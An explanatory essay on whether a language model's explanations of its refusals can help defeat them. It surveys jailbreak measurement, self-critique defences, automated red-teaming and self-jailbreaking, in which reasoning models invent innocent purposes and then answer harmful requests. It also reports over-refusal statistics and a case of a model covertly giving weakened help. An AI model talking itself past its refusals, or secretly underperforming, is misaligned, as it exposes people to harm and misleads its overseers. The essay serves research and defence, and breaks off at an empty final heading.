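# Can a Language Model's Explanations of Its Refusals Be Used to Defeat Them?

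## What is a refusal, and what kinds of explanation come with it?

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers train them to decline requests that could lead to serious harm, and the models often explain why they are declining. These explanations can help people clear up misunderstandings. Someone who asks how to blow up a balloon, and learns that the model took "blow up" to mean an explosion, can ask how to inflate one and get an answer. But explaining what was wrong with a request also hints at how to change it, which a dishonest person can exploit. A model that can judge a request, find fault with a draft answer and state the objection might also be able to find a way around that objection, whether or not anyone asks it to.

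### Statement and rationale

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) defines refusals as responses in which a model declines a request in order to maintain safety and ethical standards. This purpose distinguishes a refusal from an admission of ignorance. Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) based the taxonomy in *Cannot or Should Not?* on the same distinction, using "cannot" for limits of ability and "should not" for everything a model could do but declines to do. The distinction is less clear inside the model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared the internal activity of open-weight models during both kinds of refusal and found one dominant pattern shared by both, along with patterns specific to each. This suggests that a general commitment to decline can be at least partly separate from the grounds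 for declining.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, similarly divide the wording of a refusal into a refusal statement, the often formulaic words that decline, and a refusal rationale, which explains why. The balloon question comes from their paper, where a small model they had trained on ordinary safety data apologized, said that it could not give information on anything that might cause harm or damage, and advised caution in handling balloons. The apology and the "cannot" make up the statement, and the remark about harm is the rationale. A reply with both parts is an explained refusal, and a reply with only the statement is a bare refusal.

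It was also a false refusal, meaning the refusal of a harmless request. Developers often call this over-refusal, as Anthropic does in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.

Kim and Kim also distinguish generic rationales, which refer to "such a request", from request-specific ones, which name the action and what is harmful about it. The balloon reply mentioned balloons but didn't identify the harm, so a reader would learn that the request was refused as dangerous but would have to guess what the danger was.

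### Refusals by the model and blocks by a classifier

Companies also surround their models with safety classifiers, separate systems that check requests or outputs and can block them regardless of what the model would have said. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes training classifiers on artificial examples that the company generates from plain-language rules about what is allowed. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, distinguishes between requests stopped by an input classifier, by the model's own refusal, and by an output filter. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of prompts that look harmful but are not, classifiers blocked Claude Opus 5 on 17.4% of prompts, and the model wrote a refusal on a further 6.2%. Classifiers therefore caused roughly three in four of those failures.

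Only a refusal that the model writes can draw on the model's own judgement. The same network reads the request and produces the reply, so whatever it has learned about harm can inform both the decision and the wording. A classifier's decision comes from outside the model, and the provider's software supplies any message that goes with the block, such as the named category and one-line explanation that Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* shows to developers. Some newer classifiers do use information from inside the model. Anthropic's current system, for example, begins with a probe, a detector that takes little compute and reads the model's internal activations. But the model still does not make the decision, so persuading it would not lift the block.

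It can be hard to tell from the outside what kind of refusal a user has received. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) put the same 141 protein-design questions to 19 models and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Among the refusals by Anthropic's models, 99.8% fell under the same reason code. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that a few fixed templates were applied somewhere between the user and the model, and they doubt that the model reasoned case by case. Their interpretation is plausible, but it is inferred from outputs. A sensible reason in a template is not evidence that the model could have given that reason itself.

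### How developers train refusals

Developers train a model to refuse after it has learned to predict text. In the simplest method, they pair each harmful request with the reply they want and adjust the model to make that reply more probable. In the safety data that Kim and Kim examined, most of these replies had both a statement and a rationale. Kim and Kim attribute the balloon error to the model learning to associate the stock statement with surface features of dangerous requests, and they tested this explanation by training models on statements and rationales separately.

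*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses a safety policy to produce example answers for training its reasoning models. These models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. The developers attach the text of the relevant policy to a request and instruct a model to consult it. They record the reasoning and the answer, and a second model discards unsafe examples. Then they remove the policy from the request and train on the remaining examples, so the finished model has to recall the policy and apply it without seeing it.

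Preference training usually follows. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the developers use its scores as a reward in further training. The raters' preferences therefore shape how refusals sound. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reported that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests in Anthropic's earlier work. The resulting assistant often would not answer controversial questions, and it could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable query.

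Constitutional AI was meant to fix this, and it did so with self-critique, in which a model assesses its own answer against stated principles. Bai and colleagues started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests designed to draw out harmful answers. They asked the model to identify what was harmful in its answer under one of about ten written principles, and then to rewrite the answer without the harm. They repeated this several times, picking principles at random, and trained the original model on the final versions. Revisions were less harmful when the model wrote a critique first than when it rewrote the answer directly. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers under the principles, and its choices replaced human judgements about harm but not about helpfulness. Bai and colleagues also made it an explicit aim that the assistant should "always engage and explain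 why it refuses".

The method thus uses two abilities together: finding the fault in a text and revising the text until the fault is gone. During training, the revisions make the text less harmful. The procedure does not show whether a model could also revise a text to make it more harmful.

Anthropic has since moved from a list of separate principles to a long constitution that argues for them. The model now uses this document to write training conversations and rank possible responses. In the post introducing the constitution, Anthropic says it believes models need to understand why their developers want certain behaviour to apply broad principles in new situations. The post reports no test of this belief.

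OpenAI's newer method puts a price on explanation. Under the older approach the reward depended on whether the model correctly refused. Yuan and colleagues instead score each response for safety, *s*, and for helpfulness, *h*, both between 0 and 1, and multiply them:

*r* = *h* × *s*

A clearly unsafe answer has *s* = 0 and gets no reward, however useful it is. An answer can be helpful by doing the task or, indirectly, by giving a well-reasoned refusal and clear alternatives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a perfectly safe bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and gets a reward of 0.1. An equally safe refusal that gives its reason and suggests a safe alternative might score 0.5 and get a reward of 0.5. The explained refusal therefore gets a higher reward, as long as the explanation does not itself break the policy. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research that trains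 models to offer explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals.

### A scale of disclosure

How much of a reason the user sees can range from nothing to everything the model wrote. We can use the balloon example again to distinguish five levels.

| Level | What reaches the user | After the balloon question |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden safeguard | A weakened or altered answer, with no notice | Vague remarks on balloons that leave out how to inflate one |
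| Bare refusal | A refusal statement | "I can't help with that." |
| Named category | The statement and a broad heading | "I can't help with that. It concerns explosives." |
| Specific reason | The statement and the feature of the request behind it | "I can't help with that, because 'blow up' suggests an explosion." |
| Full chain of thought | All of the intermediate reasoning | How the model read the phrase, which rule it applied, and any doubts along the way |

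*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), published in Fortune, describes a hidden safeguard in a model released in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened help with some work on building frontier AI systems and did not tell the user. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. The step from a hidden safeguard to a bare refusal is in one respect the largest on the scale, because a user who meets a hidden safeguard does not know there is anything to ask about. Anthropic's constitution also separates the two. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a passage under which Claude may keep its reasons to itself but should be open about not helping.

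A single reply can fall at two levels, depending on who reads it. Yuan and colleagues reproduce a refusal by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. In its chain of thought, the model identified the kind of content, recalled the rule against it and concluded that it had to refuse. Its final answer was "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." That answer is a bare refusal unless the reader can also see the chain of thought, which gives nearly the whole basis for the decision.

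Generic rationales are harder to place on the scale. "This could cause harm" is a vague reason, but it gives the user no more information than a named category would, and often less. The scale also measures only how much a model or company discloses, so a detailed reason can rank high and still be wrong about what caused the refusal.

### The reasons models give

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, classified the reasons models give for refusing. They sent 200 harmful prompts in 14 categories of harm to 16 models from six model families and got 3,200 replies. They sorted the rationales by where each places responsibility, using a scheme from pragmatics, the part of linguistics that studies what people do with words. An ethics-based rationale appeals to harm, illegality or wrongness, which places the fault in the request. A policy-based rationale appeals to the model's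 guidelines or programming, which places the decision with the company. A capacity-based rationale claims that the model is unable to do the task. They did not count stock phrases such as "As an AI" as reasons, and they labelled a reply with several reasons by the one nearest to the words of refusal.

The models complied fully or in part in 21% of cases, and a safety filter blocked another 2%. Li and colleagues call those blocks "maximally bare" and leave them out of the analysis. In the remaining 77%, the models replied but did not deliver what the user had asked for. This class is slightly wider than refusals because a model can also substitute a harmless task without saying so. Of these replies, 70% gave an ethics-based rationale, 6% a policy-based one and 1% a capacity-based one, while 23% gave none. Another language model, GPT-5.5, assigned the labels and agreed with human coders on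 the rationale in 72 of 77 test cases.

The rate of bare refusals was 23% overall but varied widely between models. Three older models mostly gave bare refusals: GPT-4o in 92% of cases, Llama-3.1-8B in 77% and Llama-3.1-70B in 68%. If all 16 models contributed equally to the pool, these three would account for about 15 of the 23 percentage points, and the other 13 would average about 10% bare refusals. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, gave an ethics-based rationale 92% of the time. Explained refusals have become the norm, at least for plainly harmful requests. The prompts included no harmless questions, so the figures don't show how models explain refusals like the one about the balloon.

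The taxonomy counts a rationale as ethics-based whether it names the exact feature of the request that the model objects to or says only that the request is unethical, so the 70% figure is also not the share of refusals with a specific reason. The safest reading is that about a quarter of the replies gave no explanation and the rest disclosed something. Li and colleagues suggest that the kind of rationale may affect whether people change their behaviour, lose trust in the model or rephrase the request, but they studied only the models' replies and did not test this on users.

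### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its developers trained it to refuse. In self-jailbreaking, a reasoning model's own reasoning leads it to comply with a harmful request, without any adversarial prompt.

The usual measure of a defence is the attack success rate, the share of attempts on a test set that obtain the forbidden help. Anthropic's first generation of classifiers, for example, cut this rate from 86% to 4.4% and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38%. Both rates are needed to judge a defence, because refusing every query would bring the attack success rate to zero but make the system useless.

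A success rate per attempt is also different from a success rate per person. If someone made ten attempts, and each succeeded independently with probability 4.4%, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.956¹⁰, or about 36%. Real attempts are not independent. Ten variants of an idea that the defence handles well may all fail, while an adaptive attacker, who changes each attempt based on earlier replies, may succeed more often than the formula predicts.

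The content of a refusal could make a difference only to an adaptive attacker, who revises prompts in response to the model's replies. A test that sends a fixed list of prompts can detect whether training a model to explain itself has made the model easier or harder to jailbreak, but not whether the explanations helped an attacker, because the prompts were chosen before the model gave any explanations.

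## Does the ability to explain a refusal include the ability to get around it?

The worry that a model's ability to explain its refusals could help to defeat them rests on four premises:

1. To explain a refusal, a model must identify the features of the request that caused it.
2. Anyone who knows those features can remove them.
3. The changed request still serves the harmful end.
4. The model will help with the change.

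If all four are true, any model that can honestly explain its refusals can also help to defeat them. A weaker version needs only the first three, because a person or a different model could read the explanation and make the change instead.

### Giving a reason and finding the cause

A model can give a reason for refusing without having identified the cause of the refusal. The balloon refusal mentioned harm and damage, but Kim and Kim attributed it to the surface wording of the question. A model trained on thousands of explained refusals can produce a plausible reason for a given topic the same way it produces any other likely text.

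Researchers can test whether a model knows what drives its decisions by asking it to edit an input so that its answer changes, then giving it the edited version in a new conversation. Most such tests so far have used harmless tasks, not refusals. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, used simple predictions, such as whether a house with a certain floor area and number of rooms would cost more than $1.5 million. They ran seven models on every combination of values, so they knew exactly where each model's answer changed.

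When the models could change anything, they nearly always flipped the answer but changed far more than they needed to. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but when it had to raise the predicted price above the threshold, it chose the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases. When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change that would flip the answer, the models usually changed too little to flip it. On a task about predicting income, their average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. Across all the tasks, the models found the smallest working change about 15% of the time.

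Larger models may be better at finding edits that change their own answers. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The share of edits that flipped the model's own answer rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship with general ability, but their test was stricter. Swapping a word of praise for a word of criticism is often enough to flip the answer on a film review, and Kalyvas and colleagues did not check whether a smaller edit would also have worked.

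One condition tested whether stating a reason helps. The model first named the main reason for its answer and then edited that part of the text. The edits became smaller and closer to what human annotators had marked as important, but they flipped the answer less often. The stated reasons seemed sensible to people but were a worse guide to the model's behaviour.

Other evidence is more favourable to the argument. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models on the results of many such experiments, which made them much better at predicting whether removing a hint from a prompt would change their answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that a model's explanations helped both people and other models predict how it would answer altered questions, although the benefit depended on how the questions had changed. So models have some usable knowledge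 of what drives their answers, and training can add to it. Defending explained refusals on the grounds that models don't understand themselves would therefore be unwise.

The tendency to change too much matters for a different reason. To get around a refusal, someone has to remove what triggered it and keep what they wanted. If they change the request beyond recognition, they will probably get an answer, but it may no longer be useful to them.

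### What triggers a refusal and what makes a request harmful

Suppose an email provider blocks every message that contains the word "lottery" and tells senders why. A fraudster can leave out the word and send the same fraud, while the rule also blocks a charity's harmless announcement of its annual lottery. Now suppose the provider instead blocks messages that demand a fee to release a prize that doesn't exist, and tells senders that. This explanation is at least as specific as the first, but it doesn't help the fraudster, because taking out what the provider blocks would mean taking out the fraud itself.

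The same applies to a model. Let *T* be the set of requests it refuses and *H* the set of requests that would serve a harmful end. If *T* and *H* are identical, any change that stops the model from refusing a request also makes the request harmless. If they differ, changing a refused request can have four outcomes.

| | The model still refuses | The model now answers |
|---|---|---|
| The harmful purpose is gone | False refusal | Legitimate help |
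| The harmful purpose remains | Correct refusal | Jailbreak |

The argument that explaining a refusal helps to defeat it depends on the model refusing because of a superficial feature and the explanation accurately identifying that feature. If the model refuses because of the harm itself, an accurate explanation is of very little use to an attacker.

Part of the gap would remain even if a model had perfect judgement, because it receives only the text. The fraud filter has to infer from the message whether the prize exists, and the same question about opening a lock could come from the door's owner, a locksmith or a burglar. If a refusal lists the facts about the user that would have changed the decision, a dishonest user can claim them. Better training on wording would not fix this, but checking users' identities or professional credentials might.

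#### Refusing what is harmless

Safety training can teach a model to associate refusing with the harmless parts of harmful requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help making a fake testimonial video, where the harmless parts are asking for help and making a video. Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harm from the harmful requests in a safety training set and keep everything else. Before safety training, a small open-weight model refused 4% of the resulting harmless requests. After training on harmful requests alone, it refused all of them. When the training also included ordinary requests with helpful answers, which carried 80% of the weight, it still refused 71%.

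The researchers then replaced the ordinary requests with harmless ones that resembled the harmful training examples. Refusals of school maths problems fell from 96% to 1%, while the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests rose from 1% to 8%. A model that refused nearly all maths problems would be unsellable, so we can't infer the size of the gap in commercial systems from these figures. The results do show how the gap can arise, and that better-chosen training examples can reduce it with some loss of safety. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) describes earlier work with a similar diagnosis, "lexical overfitting", in which a model responds to particular words instead of their meaning.

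*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) examined how refusals change when a prompt's wording changes but its intent does not. Anonto and colleagues took 2,000 harmless prompts, many of which looked risky, generated five rewordings of each, and kept those that were safe, similar in meaning and different in wording. They gave about 10,000 prompts to nine models. For each refused prompt, they found the five most similar prompts that the same model had accepted and scored how differently the model processed the refused and accepted versions. They counted a refusal as severely inconsistent if the score reached a set threshold.

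Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same share of the prompts, 4.65% and 4.66%. But about 204 of Mistral's 499 refusals (40.88%) were severely inconsistent, compared with about 2 of Qwen's 500 (0.40%). OpenAI's o3 refused more often, at 8.15%, and 29.70% of its refusals were severely inconsistent. The overall rate of false refusals is therefore a poor guide to how much a model's refusals depend on wording.

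The size of the gap is harder to infer from these scores. The accepted prompts used for comparison could come from anywhere in the dataset, so some pairs were probably different requests rather than rewordings of the same one. The score also rises when one wording is more unusual than the other, so it doesn't measure how often a model reverses itself on the same request. Most importantly, every prompt was meant to be harmless, so the study covers false refusals and doesn't measure how often models answer harmful requests after someone rewords them.

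Anonto and colleagues also suggest that refusals are more consistent near wording that is actually risky. If this were true, models would be most reliable where reliability matters most. In the group of risky-looking rewordings, 28% of refusals were severely inconsistent, compared with 59% in one low-risk group. But the rate in another low-risk group was 27%. I estimate from the published rates that the three groups contained only about 18, 32 and 11 refusals, respectively.

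#### Answering what is harmful

Evidence about the harmful side of the gap comes from research on models' internal workings. A model represents each piece of text it processes as a long list of numbers. Researchers can average these lists over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction that tracks harm. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* found that this direction differs from the one that tracks refusal. Shifting the numbers for a harmless request along the harm direction made a model respond that the request could cause harm. Shifting them along the refusal direction tended to produce words of refusal without changing the model's answer about whether the request could cause harm.

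A model can therefore internally classify a request as harmless and still refuse it, or classify it as harmful and answer it. A detector that read Qwen2's harm signal correctly classified 75% of jailbreak prompts that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. In those cases, Qwen2 had information about the harm that it did not use to refuse. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about languages with little training data.

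If models often recognise harm without acting on it, developers can try to connect the two. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, added a penalty to training for each harmful request:

*L* = max(0, *m* − *p*ₕ) + max(0, *m* − *p*ᵣ)

Here *p*ₕ and *p*ᵣ measure how strongly the model's activity points along the harm and refusal directions, and *m* is a target level. The penalty disappears only when both signals reach the target. For harmless requests, a similar penalty pushes both signals down. Chua and colleagues applied the same idea to the start of the model's answer, because they found that models often detect harmful content as they write it, even when they missed the harm in the request.

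The method cut the average attack success rate by a factor of 4.67 on Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 on Qwen 2.5 7B, and also reduced false refusals. The tests used four existing jailbreak methods, so they don't show how well the defense would work against an attack designed to defeat it. Still, the result suggests that part of the gap comes from training and can be avoided. As developers close the gap, honest explanations should become less useful to attackers.

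### Will the model help?

A model that can explain a refusal ordinarily won't help someone get around it. Models trained to refuse harmful requests typically also refuse to help attack other models, as Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) note in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. To compare models as attackers, they first had to remove the safety training from 22 of them. The ability that lets a model explain a refusal can also help it recognise that a request to get around that refusal is harmful, and refuse that too.

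But this protection has failed before. Ramesh, Dou and Xu (2024), in *GPT-4 Jailbreaks Itself with Near-Perfect Success Using Self-Explanation*, used one model as both attacker and target and reported 98% success on GPT-4.

Since then, many developers have added safety classifiers, and they now train newer models against automated attackers. A success rate on GPT-4 is evidence that a leading model could once use its ability to explain refusals together with its ability to circumvent them, but it is a poor estimate of the risk from a system at the end of 2026. Researchers have also found that some reasoning models jailbreak themselves without an attacker.

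Even when a model reliably refuses to help, an attacker can use another one. Anyone can remove the safety training from a capable open-weight model, as Panfilov and colleagues did, and the attacker can then use that model without inside knowledge of the target. Developers therefore address only part of the problem by making their own models unwilling to help.

### The same abilities in defence

Repairing an unsafe answer also requires a model to find the fault in a text and remove it. Constitutional AI uses these abilities in training, and *Break the Breakout* (Kim and Cho, 2025) uses them while the model is answering. In Kim and Cho's method, the model writes an answer and a separate model scores it for harm. If the score is too high, the first model describes what is wrong with the answer and rewrites it. This can repeat until the answer passes or the process reaches a limit on the number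 of rounds.

Kim and Cho tested self-critique as a defence on two models of about 7 billion parameters that had little safety training. One round cut the attack success rate from 74.1% to 2.0% on Starling and from 79.7% to 5.3% on Zephyr. The best of the three other defences they tried left the rate at about 48% on both models. Llama 2, a model of similar size with extensive safety training, had a rate of 11.9% with no added defence.

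More rounds lowered the rate, but never to zero. Most failures happened during rewriting, when the model had correctly described the problem but then went back to following the instructions in the harmful request. So here, too, identifying a fault was not enough to remove it. Presenting the earlier exchange as data to edit, separate from the instructions, reduced the remaining success rates to 0.5% and 1.8% after one round.

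These results probably overstate how well the defence works. The same scoring model chose which answers to rewrite and judged whether the final answers were harmful, so any harmful answer it missed would count as a success. The attack prompts also came from a fixed collection, so the test is weak evidence of how the defence would fare against an attacker who adapts to it. The results show that even a weakly safeguarded model can often fix an unsafe answer after the scorer has flagged it, but not that a model can reliably detect its own unsafe answers.

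Developers can also use a model's skill at attacking to train its defences. OpenAI did this with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it built from GPT-5.5 and trained alongside a range of defending models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that the attacker found more successful attacks than human testers on a set of unfamiliar scenarios. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a later exercise of the same kind, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts against the new model succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a human-written collection from a 2025 competition. It resisted more than half of the strong attacks from classes left out of its training, and up to 89% in the best case.

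Most of this training concerned prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that a model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email or a web page. This is different from a jailbreak, which gets a model to abandon a refusal. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, so its results are only indirect evidence about them. The results do show that a developer can use a model's ability to find weaknesses to improve defences, at least with resources on the scale of a large training run.

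The developer has some advantages over an attacker. It can search for weaknesses before release, see the model's internal activity, and train on thousands of failures at once. But the attacker needs only one method that works, and can choose when to look for it.

### Who gains more as models improve?

Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. More capable models were better attackers, but they were also harder targets, and for most models the difference between the two predicted the result well. The trend they used for forecasting has the form

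logit(*p*) = 1.73*δ* − 0.79

where *p* is the predicted attack success rate and logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The capability gap, *δ*, is the logit of the attacker's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, minus the logit of the target's score. When the two models are equally capable, *δ* = 0 and the formula gives a success rate of about 31%. If the attacker scores 50% and the target 73%, the rate falls to about 7.5%. If the scores are the other way round, it rises to about 72%. These are generous conditions for an attacker, because each rate reflects the best of four methods with up to 25 attempts per harmful task.

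When a model is used against itself, the capability gap between attacker and target stays at roughly zero however capable the model becomes. If this trend holds, general progress alone would neither solve this problem nor make it worse. Progress would help developers against human attackers, whose abilities stay roughly fixed, but hurt operators of old models when stronger open-weight models appear. Four early Llama models were much harder to attack than the trend predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to unusually heavy safety training. Developers can therefore make a model harder to attack without making it more capable, though Llama 2 achieved its robustness partly by refusing too much.

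Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, compared how much computing power attackers and defenders need. For one task, spam filtering, they trained models of different sizes on examples of successful attacks, then calculated how much computing power an attacker would need to keep a 2% success rate. At every size they studied, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, when the defender doubled the computing power used for this training, the attacker could keep up by less than doubling its own. This advantage shrank as the models grew. If the trend continued, sufficiently large models would take more computing power to attack than to defend, but this is a long extrapolation because the largest model studied is small by current standards. Without the defensive training, increasing a model's size did not reliably make it more robust.

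Neither study measured whether a model's ability to explain its refusals contributed to the attacks. Researchers could test this by asking models of increasing size from the same family which feature of a request made them refuse it. They would then measure how often removing that feature changes the decision, and how often independent judges find that the new request still serves the original harmful purpose. Suppose the decision changes more often in larger models. If the new requests are also increasingly harmless, the models' refusals are coming to depend more on actual harm, and explaining them should carry less risk. If the new requests usually still serve the harmful purpose, the ability to explain refusals is becoming an ability to get around them. The test would have to use models with current defences and count false refusals too.

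## Can a reasoning model talk itself out of refusing with no attacker present?

Someone who wants to get around a refusal can invent an innocent purpose for a harmful request, and some reasoning models invent one themselves. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) describes models that recognised a request as harmful, thought of an innocent reason for it that the user had not given, and then helped.

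### Harmless training, harmful answers

Yong and Bach tested nine open-weight reasoning models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. These included three sizes of s1.1, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a Nemotron model from Nvidia, and two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller models trained to imitate R1's output. Developers had made each of the nine by training an existing model to reason, typically on harmless problems in mathematics, science or code.

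Yong and Bach sent each model 313 plainly harmful requests with no jailbreak and had GPT-5 score the answers from 1 to 5. They counted any score above 1 as harmful, including a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail. The reasoning models gave harmful answers to between 60% and 95% of the requests, compared with less than 5% for the models they were built from. Yong and Bach call this percentage an attack success rate, even though there was no attacker. Because the threshold for harm was so low, the figures are a better guide to how often refusal failed than to how much dangerous help the models gave.

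GPT-5 also searched the chains of thought for sentences in which the model justified helping. Yong and Bach counted a harmful answer as self-jailbreaking if its chain of thought contained at least one such sentence. Roughly 20% to 60% of the harmful answers met this definition, depending on the model. GPT-5's labels were reliable. On 250 examples the researchers had labelled by hand, it found 93% of the chains with self-jailbreaking, and about 94% of its flags were correct. But finding such a sentence doesn't prove that it caused the answer, and the remaining harmful answers need another explanation. One possible explanation is ordinary forgetting, since earlier studies had found that further training on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse.

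The justifications fell into six groups: the user meant well, the situation was hypothetical, helping might do some good, a legal exception might apply, the purpose was educational, or the request was for a work of fiction. The first three were among the most common. Yong and Bach found none of the usual phrases in the roughly 1,000 training problems for s1.1, so that model had not copied its justifications from them.

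In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When asked directly whether the requests were safe, the models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because every request in the test was harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

### What changes inside the model

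Yong and Bach wanted to know why models help with requests they recognise as harmful, so they measured two directions in a model's internal activity, one that tracks compliance and one that tracks perceived harm. They focused on s1.1-7B, which was made by training an existing model on harmless problems. After reading a harmful request but before starting to reason, s1.1-7B already showed activity that pointed strongly towards complying, while the original model's activity pointed strongly the other way. The training had therefore made the model more inclined to comply.

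The reasoning then added to this effect. In 102 hand-checked examples, the researchers stopped the model at a self-jailbreaking sentence and had the model rewrite that sentence until it no longer justified helping, leaving all the earlier text unchanged. The original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived-harm score by 2.9. The rewritten sentences changed compliance by only −0.2 and perceived harm by only 0.1. When the researchers artificially strengthened the perceived-harm signal after a self-jailbreaking sentence, the model refused more often. This is good evidence that such sentences can weaken a refusal, at least in the one small model the researchers studied closely.

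*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) also found that poorly aligned reasoning models recognize harm while they reason. In that study, though, the internal refusal signal held steady through most of the reasoning and dropped sharply at the end. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. The two studies tracked different signals, so they could both be right. A model's recognition of harm might weaken gradually while its tendency to refuse drops sharply near the end.

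### Does the reasoning decide the outcome?

A chain of thought could also merely justify a decision the model has already made. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested this on four open-weight models. For each of about 2,400 harmful or borderline requests, they had a model write five chains of thought, and then five answers from each chain. If a model always refused after some of these chains and always complied after the others, we could predict whether it would refuse from the request and the chain together, but not from the request alone.

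The researchers scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. For each request, they compared the standard deviation of all the scores with the standard deviation among answers that followed a single chain of thought.

| Model | Same request | Same request and chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
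| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of this fall would happen even if the reasoning had no effect, because a group of five answers tends to vary less than a group of 25. The clearest evidence comes from requests where the answers were split overall but nearly unanimous after any one reasoning chain. The request was identical each time, so the difference must have come from what the model wrote while reasoning.

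On these requests, the distilled Llama model's first sentence often determined whether it refused. Two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes. GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about its safety policies, moved more gradually towards refusing or complying. Reasoning can also protect a refusal. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that the distilled Llama model's refusals were harder to reverse with its chain of thought in place than without it.

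Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, give reasons to doubt that models deliberate much about safety. They trained a simple detector to predict whether each of four open-weight models would refuse, using the model's internal activity at the first token of its reasoning. Given one request that the model went on to refuse and one that it answered, the detector ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time. They then cut chains of thought short at different points and sampled several answers from each. If *q* is the share of those answers that refuse, the measure

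4*q*(1 − *q*)

is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2, about what a 95-to-5 split would give.

Between 15% and 34% of the chains switched at least once between sentences that favoured refusing and sentences that favoured complying. Most of these switches, 71% to 92% depending on the model, had no statistically significant effect on the answer. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in decisions about whether to use a software tool. They could often read the decision before the reasoning began, and when they altered it inside the model, the reasoning often justified the new choice.

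These findings don't contradict Yamaguchi and colleagues, who also found that many outcomes barely depended on the chain of thought. Even if a detector predicts most outcomes, the reasoning can still decide the rest. When a change of direction in Ri and colleagues' study had a significant effect, it usually pushed the answer the way the text implied. This probably means that some of the self-jailbreaking sentences Yong and Bach counted changed the answer and others were excuses with no effect.

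Ri and colleagues also compared each model's answers with reasoning switched on and off. The usual outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests. Where it changed, three models tended to comply more with reasoning on, for both harmless and harmful requests, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more. The effect of reasoning on safety therefore varies by model, and may depend on how the developer trained it.

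### Why hiding explanations would not help

In self-jailbreaking, the user makes an ordinary harmful request and the model answers it, so there is no refusal to explain. The model draws on its chain of thought when it writes the answer, whether or not the user can see that reasoning. A company that stopped explaining its refusals and hid all of the reasoning would therefore have just as many of these failures. By contrast, the information in an explained refusal can do damage only if it reaches an attacker.

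However, someone has to read the reasoning to notice the problem. Yong and Bach could label individual sentences because the models they studied expose their full chains of thought. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of monitoring, gives each sentence in a chain of thought one of 16 labels, according to whether it moves towards harm, away from it or neither. Companies' own monitors need access to the reasoning, whether or not users can see it.

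### Training models to reason about safety

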